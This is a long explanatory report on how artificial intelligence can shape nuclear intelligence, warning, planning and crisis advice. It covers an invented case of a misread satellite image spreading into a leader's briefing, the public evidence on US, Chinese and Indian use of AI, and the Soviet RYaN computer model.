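# Artificial intelligence around nuclear weapons: intelligence, warning, targeting, cyber operations and crisis advice

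## Where can AI affect a nuclear decision without controlling a launch?

A state's nuclear enterprise consists of its warheads, the missiles, aircraft and submarines that deliver them, the crews and bases that keep those ready, sensors that can detect an attack, and a way for the leader to send orders that the right people will obey and nobody else can forge. Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) in the nuclear enterprise has mostly focused on the order to launch. AI can also change the work that comes before any such order, including how people collect intelligence, watch for incoming missiles, search for the other side's forces, draw up strike plans and advise the leader, even if people still decide whether to launch.

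To launch a nuclear missile, a leader gives an order, and a chain of people passes it down and is supposed to stop any order that lacks proper authority. Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that no known arrangement has a literal button that ignites a missile's engines. Computers support nearly every link in the chain. Lin treats AI as one more way of programming a computer, so in principle AI could be used wherever computers already are.

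### Command, control and the machinery beneath them

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is often confused with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the exercise of authority over nuclear operations by the head of state. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority: the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. A US president exercises NC2 by ordering a strike or ordering one to stop. NC3 includes the radar that detected the attack, the conference call with advisers, the aircraft that relays the order to submarines and the crew that authenticates it.

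NC3 is large and old. An estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the American version at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread over several military services and commands. They connect the President to bombers, ballistic missile submarines and intercontinental missiles in silos.

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The definitions below follow *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The right-hand column shows how much each function depends on gathering or interpreting information, because AI has most to offer there.

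| Function | What it covers | Gathering or interpreting information |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events | The whole of the job |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Heavy: planners need to know where targets are and how well they would withstand a blast |
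| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about using nuclear weapons | Heavy: advisers interpret the situation and estimate what each option would achieve |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | Some, mostly about the state's own weapons and crews |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute or terminate operations, or to destroy or disable weapons | Little: orders go out and reports come back |

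Official documents classify these functions differently. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook, lists them under NC3, while the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2020) lists them under NC2. The difference matters little, because the functions are tasks and NC3 is what people use to perform them.

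AI can affect a nuclear decision through adjacent systems, which are outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) but produce output that can still reach the people who decide on nuclear use. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage for a conventional campaign is an adjacent system if its findings end up in a briefing about the enemy's missile forces. NC3 systems are themselves hard to separate from conventional ones. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes a US government audit which found that most NC3 systems also serve conventional operations. This sharing, called entanglement, makes an attack on a conventional asset hard to tell from an attack on a nuclear one.

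Lin gives an example in which AI has no role in nuclear command. A state lets an AI system launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide the enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun.

### Warning, retaliation and the pressure to strike first

Intelligence that an adversary may be preparing to attack, hours to months ahead, is strategic warning. It comes from satellite pictures, intercepted messages, troop movements and much else, and somebody has to interpret it, because preparations for an exercise can look very like preparations for war. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that missiles or aircraft are already on their way, and it arrives minutes before impact. (Usage varies: Saltini and colleagues put the detection of missile launches under "strategic warning".)

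The Department of Defense divides American tactical warning into four steps: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. First, sensors detect and report an event. Staff then combine the sensor data with intelligence about anything that might be hostile. In the third step, officers check automated displays by speaking with the sensor sites. Finally, a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress, and an emergency conference conveys that judgment to the President. Two sources that work on different physical principles, usually radar and infrared satellites, should detect the same event. Intelligence enters at the second step and can corroborate the sensors at the third, so an assessment from the previous week can influence even the fastest part of the system.

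Minutes matter when a state fears losing its ability to retaliate. A state has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. States usually secure this capability with submarines at sea and missiles on trucks, which are hard for an attacker to find. A counterforce attack tries to take the capability away by striking the other side's nuclear forces, including its silos, bomber and submarine bases and command centres, instead of its cities or industry.

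Because missiles in silos cannot be hidden, a state that relies on them may plan to launch on warning, which means firing on evidence of an incoming attack before it lands. This plan keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but false evidence could start a nuclear war.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Shanahan adopts the physicist James Acton's definition, under which a relationship is stable if neither side has, *or believes it has*, reason to change its force posture for fear that the other might use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Because beliefs count, a tool that is bad at finding submarines could still undermine stability if the submarines' owner believed it worked well. Better information can also steady a crisis. The U.S. Air Force argues that resilient NC3 strengthens stability by giving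 civilian leaders as much time as possible to decide.

### From autocomplete to the launch order

Lin places the possible uses of AI on a spectrum. At one end, a computer decides whether to launch. Lin calls this absurd on its face and knows of no serious proposal for it. At the other end, an official uses a word processor's autocomplete while writing a report on missile maintenance. Strictly speaking, this is AI in nuclear command and control, but nobody objects to it.

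Most of the serious proposals lie in between, and Lin picks out four. AI could predict when a missile part will fail, so that crews can replace it just beforehand. It could work out the best flight path for a cruise missile before any conflict. It could combine data from a region's sensors to detect an incoming air attack. And it could offer commanders possible courses of action before or during a war. The consequences of a mistake vary greatly among these uses. A wrong prediction about a part wastes the part or grounds a missile, but it may be impossible to undo the harm from a wrong recommendation in a crisis. Lin adds that no one outside government knows which of these uses any particular state has adopted.

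*Left of Launch*, a short overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, groups the uses of AI in a similar way, under four headings: security and defence; intelligence and warning; modelling, simulation and data analysis; and logistics and maintenance. The title refers to a timeline on which all four come well before any decision to fire.

Keeping AI out of launch control still leaves it able to influence the decision to launch. Lin imagines a system that automates every step from the first satellite signal to a high-confidence recommendation to the leader. This would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, because a person still makes the decision, but that person would have only the information the machine supplied.

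Three kinds of AI matter for the uses in the middle. Pattern recognition is the oldest and most widespread. Engineers show a model many labelled examples, such as images with and without missile launchers, and training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model's answers fit the labels. The model then uses those numbers to classify new images by their statistical resemblance to the examples. Nobody can read the numbers to find out why the model gave a particular answer, and it may do badly on a scene unlike anything in its training set.

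Large language models (LLMs) are systems trained on text that answer questions, summarise and draft. They can read more reports in a minute than an analyst can in a week. They are weak in this field partly because, as Shanahan observes, there is very little real experience for them to learn from. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, and few crises have come close to nuclear use. War games and decades of deterrence theory fill the gap, so a model may reproduce theorists' assumptions. In September 2025, Shanahan judged that even the most advanced LLMs were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. That judgement applies to the models of that year, but better models will still have few real cases to learn from.

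AI agents take a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. When an LLM only summarises a folder of reports, someone has to choose the folder. An agent could choose the folder itself, query a database, request a new satellite image and send the result to a mailing list. A person used to be present at each of these steps. Shanahan expects it to be much easier to give an agent a task than to enforce a list of things it must not do.

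### One satellite image, followed to a leader's desk

In an invented case, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a crisis over a third country. B keeps some of its missiles on heavy trucks that can disperse from their garrison in a forest. The first step in this case is close to one in the CSIS overview, where vision models help to detect the movement of mobile launchers while a human still makes any decision about nuclear use.

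1. At dawn one of A's satellites photographs the garrison. A vision model marks six objects outside the shelters as probable launchers, each with a score of 0.8. The previous day's image showed two. Four of the six are really fuel trucks under camouflage nets, a sight that was rare in the training images. The error enters here, and it is also easiest to catch here. An imagery analyst who opens the picture may recognise the trucks, and a radar satellite on a later pass may settle the question. But the model flags hundreds of images a day, the analyst opens only the doubtful ones, and 0.8 looks good. It means "right four times in five" only if somebody has tested the model on images like this one.

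2. An LLM condenses the morning's flags and several dozen written reports into one page. The entry for the garrison was "six probable launchers, four partly obscured". In the summary it has become "six launchers have left their shelters, consistent with preparations to disperse". The word "probable" has gone, and a claim about B's purpose has appeared that no sensor recorded. Anyone who put the two sentences side by side would see both changes. The point of the tool, though, was to spare people from reading the originals.

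3. A human analyst merges the page into an assessment, along with an intercepted order for fuel and a report from an allied intelligence service. The allied report also mentions launchers in the open, and the analyst takes it for confirmation. In fact the allies had received A's own flag that morning and repeated it, so one misread photograph now counts as two pieces of evidence. An editor who traced each item to its origin would find this out, provided that the items still carried their origins with them. The analyst signs the assessment, which nowhere mentions software.

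4. That evening A's leader sees a single line on a slide: B is dispersing its mobile missiles, confidence high. The leader may well ask how sure the analysts are. Nobody asks whether a model identified the trucks, because nobody in the room knows that a model was involved. The last chance to catch the error is an adviser who insists on seeing the photograph.

If A now puts its bombers on alert, B will notice and have a real reason to move its launchers. The next image of the garrison may be accurate, which will make the first one seem accurate too.

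If the false report had come from a missile-warning radar, the second kind of sensor might have contradicted it. The dispersal report was not checked this way, yet it can still affect the warning system later. An officer who sees an ambiguous infrared signal that night will combine it with current intelligence, as the procedure requires, and that intelligence now includes the false report that B is dispersing its missiles. The model can also make the opposite error. If it overlooks launchers that really have left, there is no flag or summary for an adviser to question.

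### Confidence that nobody examined

Shanahan regards automated launch authority as the gravest danger, but a well-understood one that states can fairly easily rule out. He worries more that AI in the surrounding systems may give leaders false confidence in their information, and that they may not know AI was involved. He describes four ways AI could have this influence. Errors can cascade between connected systems. Adjacent systems can influence a decision even where officials closely watch AI inside nuclear command, control and communications. LLMs in everyday office use can shape assessments that later feed nuclear planning. Agents can act in ways that nobody predicted. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes each of these more dangerous under time pressure, although he warns that dismissing a correct machine could do equal damage.

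Some of these problems predate AI. Leaders have always relied on intelligence without seeing how it was produced, and human analysts also drop a "probable" or count one source twice. Shanahan accepts that some of AI's effects may hardly differ from those that existed before it. He also documents no case in which AI misled a nuclear decision-maker, so his argument rests on how the systems connect and how people behave around them. However, AI can make errors more uniform. One model that examines ten photographs may make the same mistake each time, whereas ten analysts would make different mistakes. The agreement among the model's results then looks like corroboration.

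The argument also does not depend on how far AI has already entered nuclear command. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or into formal nuclear decision-making. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration was already under way in the United States, which they inferred from official statements and from AI companies' work with the nuclear weapons laboratories. The use of AI in systems adjacent to NC3 is less open to dispute, and Shanahan calls its arrival there all but certain.

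At minimum, Shanahan wants any assessment that supports the development of nuclear options to state whether generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, helped to make it. In the invented crisis, this would have given the leader a reason to ask for the photograph. It would have missed the first error, because a vision model that labels trucks is not generative. The disclosure would also have had to survive every later round of merging and summary. More broadly, Shanahan wants states to map AI's possible influence through their conventional systems as well, and to show the results to senior civilian and military leaders before a crisis.

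Lin assesses each application of AI separately. He considers a use less risky if mistakes do little harm, if industry already does something similar, if people have time to review the output, if they can check it against a known truth, if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if some independent mechanism can limit the damage. He offers no formula for weighing these conditions, but the more of them hold, the better the case for the use. The vision model does fairly well, because whether an object is a launcher has a definite answer and A had all day to check. The LLM's remark about preparations to disperse does badly, because it is a judgement of intent, which Lin thinks AI is poorly suited to make, and no photograph could have confirmed it.

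Lin and Shanahan differ most over the harmless end of Lin's line, where Lin puts text completion. Shanahan thinks that LLMs, though they seem remote from nuclear weapons, arguably pose a more immediate and underestimated risk than other forms of AI. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since finishing a word is very different from drafting a paragraph. But the same word processor can offer both, and an official who goes from the first to the second may not notice the move along Lin's line. Where a use belongs on that line also depends on who reads the result. An LLM's summary for a logistics office is low-stakes, but the stakes rise if somebody pastes it into an assessment of whether B is about to attack.

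## What are nuclear-armed states known to be doing with AI?

Whether a use of AI can affect a nuclear decision depends on who reads its output, and governments rarely publish that. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Outsiders piece together what these states do with AI from testimony, speeches, contracts, research papers and news reports. A claim often looks firmer in somebody's summary than in the document behind it, so it helps to grade the evidence:

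- **Officially confirmed:** a government document or a serving official makes the claim on the record.
- **Documented:** a contract, procurement notice or technical paper supports it.
- **Reported:** it rests on journalists or outside analysts.
- **Speculative:** somebody has reasoned that a system would benefit from AI, and concludes that it may contain some.

A high grade may confirm only a plan, as when an officer announces that his command will use AI. The AI may not work or even exist yet.

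The widest recent collection of claims about what nuclear-armed states are doing with AI is Saalman's (2026) *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). She found far more official material on the United States than on China, and very little on India.

### The United States: plans on the record

The clearest official statement is from March 2025, when General Anthony Cotton led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which plans for and operates American nuclear forces. He told a Senate subcommittee that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning), and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. He asked for data scientists and for computing platforms at several levels of classification, and saw a chance "to bridge the gap toward adopting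 AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The word "gap" suggests that most adoption within the nuclear architecture still lay ahead.

Cotton had already said in October 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled tools for decision support, under human leadership. A month later, in remarks that appear in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he said that if the President told him what to achieve, he would now have to ask for a couple of hours to work out how to do it. He would much rather come back with options in a couple of minutes. He also wanted AI to speed up intelligence products and reports on the state of his own forces. He ruled out anything like the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. Under this scheme, the President would still choose among options that software had helped to prepare.

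Cotton called for research into cascading errors, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). Shanahan made these concerns central to his argument a year later.

At a 2025 symposium that TWZ attended, Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, said that AI has to be part of the next generation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He wanted it to pick the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the crews who would carry out a strike. He said signals would travel in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and a human operator could not tell which. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed using AI for predictive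 maintenance and for analyzing cyber threats. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that the President would always decide whether to use the weapons.

Neuman's proposal falls under force direction. It would not change the President's authority, but it would operate within NC3, where a lost or delayed order could have very serious consequences. As a safeguard, he proposed that a person make sure the transmitted data are right. But he also said that a person could not judge which paths were safe, so this check would cover only the message, and people would largely have to trust the machine's choice of route.

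AI is better established in maintaining the weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, published a strategy in March 2024 for using AI to speed up design, simulate materials, compare inspection data with computer models and monitor ageing warheads. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, and that it would help install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Saalman lists both the strategy and the announcement. This work concerns whether warheads would function and is far removed from advice on using them.

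There is less evidence of AI in the delivery systems. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident II submarine missile, and she notes that the Minuteman III missile has sophisticated navigation but does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. The Air Force announced in 2023 that it planned to fit B-52 bombers with pods whose sensors use AI. Saalman reasons that the B-2 bomber probably has similar tools because it has similar needs, but this is speculative.

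### What has changed since Cotton

Admiral Richard Correll, who took over STRATCOM in December 2025, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war, The Washington Times (2026) reported. At the command's Deterrence Symposium that summer, he listed AI integration and NC3 modernisation as separate items, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. That wording leaves open whether the AI is going into NC3 or into other things the Pentagon is buying.

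His August 2026 speech to an intelligence-technology conference was more about threats. According to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026), he said AI will certainly be present in future conflict because it already is. He warned that adversaries might use it to improve cyberattacks and speed up targeting, which would leave less time for decisions. That prospect gives a commander a reason to want faster tools himself, although the speech, as reported, does not describe STRATCOM's own tools.

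An interview that Correll and the head of US Transportation Command gave to the news site DefenseScoop is more direct evidence of practice, though the version cited here is a Spanish translation, Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*. Both commanders describe growing use of AI to speed up planning, and Correll says that it helps his staff to shorten their decision cycles. It is unclear from the interview how much of this work is nuclear. STRATCOM supplies surveillance and intelligence to other commands, and much of the interview concerns logistics, such as aircraft, routes, weather and sea conditions. The interview therefore supports the claim that STRATCOM uses AI for planning much better than the claim that it uses AI to plan nuclear strikes.

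General-purpose language models have spread through the rest of the department. In December 2024 it announced four trials of the most advanced commercial AI, covering 15 uses that ranged from command and control to software development. A year later it opened GenAI.mil, a website meant to give some three million military and civilian staff access to commercial LLMs, beginning with Google's Gemini. At its launch the site was for sensitive but unclassified material, so staff should not use it for secret war plans, but they can use it for drafts, background papers and summaries of public reporting. Shanahan thought people underestimated this everyday use.

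The department also wants AI in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior officers see a key role for it in the shield's command-and-control system. Golden Dome's operators would track the same incoming missiles as the people who warn the President, although the shield would not launch nuclear weapons.

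### How far has integration gone?

Experts draw very different conclusions from this record. In 2025 Shanahan saw no sign of plans to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or nuclear decision-making, while Saltini and colleagues thought the United States was very probably integrating it.

In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat". They said the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent campaign in Iran. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic the same month, cites government documents, contracts and commanders' statements as signs that the AI used for the strikes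 on Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal.

Shanahan's judgement is hard to reconcile with what American officers had already said. Neuman, whose job was to set requirements, had declared AI a necessary part of the next NC3, and Cotton had spoken of decision-support tools in development. Scharre and Depp add that work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 has continued. Shanahan could reply that speeches don't prove a programme exists, or that by AI in nuclear decision-making he didn't mean tools for routing messages or detecting intruders. On that narrower reading he may well be right. Saalman's long list includes no AI system in American service that judges whether a missile attack is under way or drafts nuclear options for the President. She does find potential for AI in radio receivers, aircrew terminals and the President's conference calls, all on an Air Force list, but this doesn't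 show that AI is in use there.

The "back seat" finding is about priorities, and it is probably the best description of where the money and attention have gone. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because two of the department's leading uses of AI are planning and intelligence analysis, and the results of that work can end up in a nuclear briefing.

The New Republic covers that adjacent work, using "left of launch" in a more aggressive sense than the CSIS overview does, to mean stopping an adversary's missiles before they fly, by cyberattack, sabotage or a pre-emptive strike. Its main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a documented $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making". A trade publication reported in 2024 that Rhombus also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The magazine infers from this a role in attacks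 on nuclear forces, and it also infers that commanders who liked the results in Iran will want the same against a nuclear-armed enemy. The first inference has some basis, since a tool that tracks launches could help to find launchers, but the contract does not establish it.

### China: old contracts and a great many "mays"

China's government publishes principles for its nuclear forces but few details. Its arms-control white paper of November 2025 describes work on early warning, command and control, and rapid response. Saalman cites no official Chinese document that places AI in a particular nuclear weapon or warning system. China's most specific official statement about AI and nuclear weapons is Xi Jinping's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

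Procurement records are more concrete. Many of those in Saalman's survey date from 2020 and come from a 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Chinese military units and state aerospace institutes ordered software that analyses satellite images and combines data from several sources. The army bought from a company that advertises automated decision-making. The navy gave an ocean-mapping contract to a firm whose products include a side-scanning device that could help find submarines.

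The navy's contract was for mapping, and the survey does not show that the navy bought the device. Another contract was for an AI-based "early warning platform" that monitors for cyber threats rather than missiles. All of these are adjacent systems at most, and by 2026 they were six years old and predated the current generation of language models.

The *South China Morning Post* reported in January 2024 that Chinese military researchers had connected an experimental AI system to two commercial language models, and in March 2025 that the armed forces were using the Chinese model DeepSeek for non-combat support. Neither report links the models to nuclear command. Scientists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, have published work on deep learning, including a way to simulate the debris from very fast collisions. This work resembles that of the American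 laboratories, though China says much less about its purpose.

Saalman makes stronger claims about the weapons themselves in her executive summary than in her detailed account. In the summary, she writes that China "has integrated" functions such as precision guidance and situational awareness into the DF-26 missile and the H-6N and H-20 bombers. The detailed account mostly explains how AI *could* help. The table's grades for some of her Chinese and Indian examples follow the detailed account.

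| System | What Saalman's detailed account supports | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DF-26 missile (China) | AI pattern recognition would help it to hit moving ships | Speculative |
| H-6N and H-20 bombers (China) | May have decision aids and software that combines sensor data | Speculative |
| CJ-10 cruise missile (China) | Potentially uses AI for manoeuvre, targeting and stealth | Speculative |
| Hypersonic glide vehicles (China) | An air force academy has worked on AI that predicts their course | Reported |
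| Jilin-1 observation satellite (China) | Carries AI that identifies small objects with 95 per cent precision | Reported |
| Agni and Prithvi missiles (India) | A laboratory director said that AI streamlines their production | Official statement, known through a defence website |
| Rafale F3-R fighter (India) | Has a Thales processor that handles images up to 100 times faster than before | Reported |
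| Mirage 2000 fighter (India) | France has upgraded its own Mirages with AI, so India's may have some too | Speculative |

The entry for hypersonic gliders, which are missiles that manoeuvre on their way down, covers research on software that predicts a glider's course. Such software helps whoever is trying to track or intercept the glider. The research is not evidence that China's own gliders carry AI, though a reader could easily mistake it for that.

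Even the reported items can be poorly sourced. Saalman writes that an AI-equipped Chinese satellite tracked the American carrier *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022, and that details of radar images of a US naval base emerged in May 2024. For both she cites an *Asia Times* article dated April 2022, before either event. The events may well have happened, but if that date is correct, the article cannot be evidence for them.

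### India: modern aircraft, official silence

Indian officials talk readily about military AI, especially drones and surveillance for the country's borders, but say almost nothing about nuclear uses. A 2018 defence task force mentioned nuclear warfare as one area for AI, without giving specifics. A July 2022 government report on AI in defence covers uses from logistics to autonomous weapons but does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman adds that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject with her.

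The best evidence of India's use of AI concerns factories and imported aircraft. In February 2025 the head of the Defence Research and Development Laboratory said that AI was helping to streamline missile production, including production of the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. This could make the missiles cheaper or more reliable, but it does not directly affect a decision to fire them.

The Rafale matters more for intelligence. It can carry nuclear weapons, and its AI processes reconnaissance images, so the same aircraft could help find targets in a conventional war and also form part of the nuclear force. An adversary would have trouble telling which role it was in, with or without AI. India agreed to buy 26 naval Rafales in April 2025. Saalman calls these AI-enabled too, but says the exact nature of the AI is unclear. She also reports that the Indian navy may be adding AI to the system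 that monitors engines, power and damage on its next warships, including nuclear vessels.

### Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

Saalman's survey does not cover the other six nuclear-armed states, and other sources give only fragmentary information about them. France, which supplies the Rafale, also flies it in a nuclear role. French aircraft may carry the same image processor, but this is inferred from the Indian version. The United Kingdom's 2022 defence AI strategy promised to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, wording that allows for such use but does not confirm it.

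Pakistan and North Korea appear in this section as countries that others monitor with AI. Rhombus tracks North Korea's launches, and Rhombus officials say their software also examined activity at Pakistani bases. Israel fought alongside the United States in the Iran campaign, where AI supported American intelligence and planning, but this is not evidence about Israel's nuclear force, which its government does not acknowledge.

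Russia's best-known automated system is Perimeter, which Soviet engineers built in the 1980s to pass on a launch order if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Discussions of AI and nuclear war often mention it, but technology that old is little evidence of how Russia uses machine learning today.

These fragments of evidence are not enough to support a ranking or to establish whether any of the six nuclear forces uses AI.

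### Why the public record misleads

Secrecy hides particular systems and also distorts comparisons between states, because a count of published examples reflects a state's openness as much as its progress. The United States publishes doctrine, budgets and testimony, so a search turns up dozens of American projects. China's public discussion of AI does not mention its submarine missiles. That could mean that the missiles use no AI, or that nobody is allowed to write about it.

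Officials also choose what to reveal. Cotton told his audience in 2024 that adversaries "must know" that American command and control is always ready. An official trying to deter adversaries has good reason to make the technology sound capable, but must also reassure Americans in the same speech that no machine will start a war. Officials can serve both aims by talking about speed and human control, without explaining what the software does.

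According to The New Republic, the main product of Rhombus, a vendor, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent accuracy rate means very little without the list of predictions. If most of them concerned bases where nothing was likely to happen, a program that always forecast a quiet day might have scored higher. The type of error also matters, because 7,000 false alarms about missile movements would be far worse than 7,000 errors about supply convoys.

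Rhombus also claims to have calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases, which might have looked like nuclear escalation, was not. If true, this would be a valuable case of AI preventing a misreading. However, the claim comes from company officials, and one of the firm's most prominent champions, the retired general Stanley McChrystal, is its adviser.

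Writers also use "AI" to mean different things. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and treats AI as something that could improve how those systems process and present information. The same radar station could truthfully be described as having used AI for decades if the term covers this existing automation, or as not using it yet if the term is reserved for machine learning. Both descriptions may refer to software that applies rules an engineer wrote. A procurement notice that only calls a product "intelligent" doesn't show whether it is software of that kind or a model trained on examples.

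## Can AI tell whether an adversary is preparing to attack?

Analysts who try to foresee an attack begin with a list of indicators, which are things an adversary would have to do first. Before a nuclear war, a state might disperse its bombers, send submarines to sea, call up reservists and move its leaders into bunkers. Analysts collect information on these indicators, compare it with normal activity, and then judge what the adversary intends. AI can help a great deal with collection and comparison, but judging intent is much harder. Soviet intelligence in the early 1980s showed how badly the process can go when its managers have largely made up their minds about intent in advance.

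### From a list of signs to a judgement of intent

A useful sign that an adversary is preparing to attack is an action, preferably an expensive one, that it would be unlikely to take for any other reason. In June 1984 the director of the CIA, William Casey, sent President Reagan a list of odd Soviet behaviour, which included ending military support for the harvest and converting tractor plants to make tanks. Casey advised separating political bluster from acts that carried a large cost, since a government can frighten people more cheaply with speeches. His memorandum features in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed American intelligence for the White House. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews for the report, which is now partly declassified.

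An LLM could suggest further indicators, but it would draw them from what people have already written about how wars begin. AI is more useful for collection. Object detection can count aircraft or trucks in far more pictures than analysts have time to view. Cueing uses one sensor's findings to direct another. A radar satellite, which works through cloud, may detect a change at an airfield, and software can then direct an optical satellite to photograph the place on its next pass. CSIS suggests that vision models could improve this kind of cueing. Cueing saves time, but it also concentrates attention on places that already look suspicious. If satellites photograph a garrison four times as often as before, they will probably record more movement there even if the garrison is no more active.

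Machine translation extends the search to material that linguists would not have time to read. In the spring of 1984, an East German ammunition plant switched to 24-hour production, and the authorities in several Polish cities called up women for a short military exercise. A program that scanned every regional newspaper in a dozen languages might find such facts and put them side by side. It could also mistake a conditional threat for an unconditional one, which would be a serious error in a defence minister's speech.

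Analysts have to know what an ordinary day looks like to recognise an unusual one. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a "pattern of life", a person's daily routine, to whole organisations, including those that run nuclear weapons. Machine learning can match many such patterns almost instantly. In the simplest version, software records how many vehicles leave a base each day, calculates the average and the usual spread, and flags any day that falls well outside that range.

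This only works if the baseline is sound. In November 1983 Soviet air units in East Germany stopped flying for about a week. American analysts did not find this strange at first, because the anniversary of the Russian Revolution fell during that week. According to the Board, they also seem to have assumed that readiness had not changed in units they had no information about. Software will make the same error if it treats a missing observation as a normal one.

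An LLM can then condense everything into a page for the people who must judge intent. But the same facts may fit several intentions. In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded firmly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, and that Soviet talk of one was propaganda. The Board thought the evidence was too weak for such certainty. It set out three possible explanations: Moscow was using propaganda and deception to stop the deployment of new American missiles; factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the threat for their own purposes; or Soviet leaders really did fear a first strike. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe the fear was genuine, because he knew the idea of an American attack was preposterous.

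McFarlane's reaction was part of a wider pattern. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a 1995 contractor study which found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of a first strike. More pictures of airfields would not have corrected this, because the analysts did not understand how the Soviets saw the United States. Agahi thinks AI systems may also lack the political and military context needed to judge intent.

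### The Soviet RYaN programme

The RYaN programme, named with a Russian acronym for a nuclear missile attack, combined a computer model with a worldwide search for signs that the United States was about to strike. American documents call it VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise".

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the 1970s. According to the Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. The database held over 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program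 combined the data into a single number for Soviet power, on a scale that fixed American power at 100. The Politburo received monthly reports based on the results.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's calculated position in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold: below it, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

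The score measured strength rather than preparation for war. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive superiority. The model could estimate how close the United States was to superiority, but it could not test whether superiority would lead to an attack. Because the data covered the Soviet economy, economic problems there could lower the score and make an American strike seem closer, even if the United States had done nothing.

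It is unclear how much the Politburo relied on the model. The Board says Soviet leaders depended heavily on it, and suspects it appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans based on the scores, and the model apparently had no link to military operational plans. One passage, whose source is redacted, claims that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of its score falling below 40. The headline of Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* overstates the Board's evidence by claiming that the program helped Moscow decide when to launch a nuclear war.

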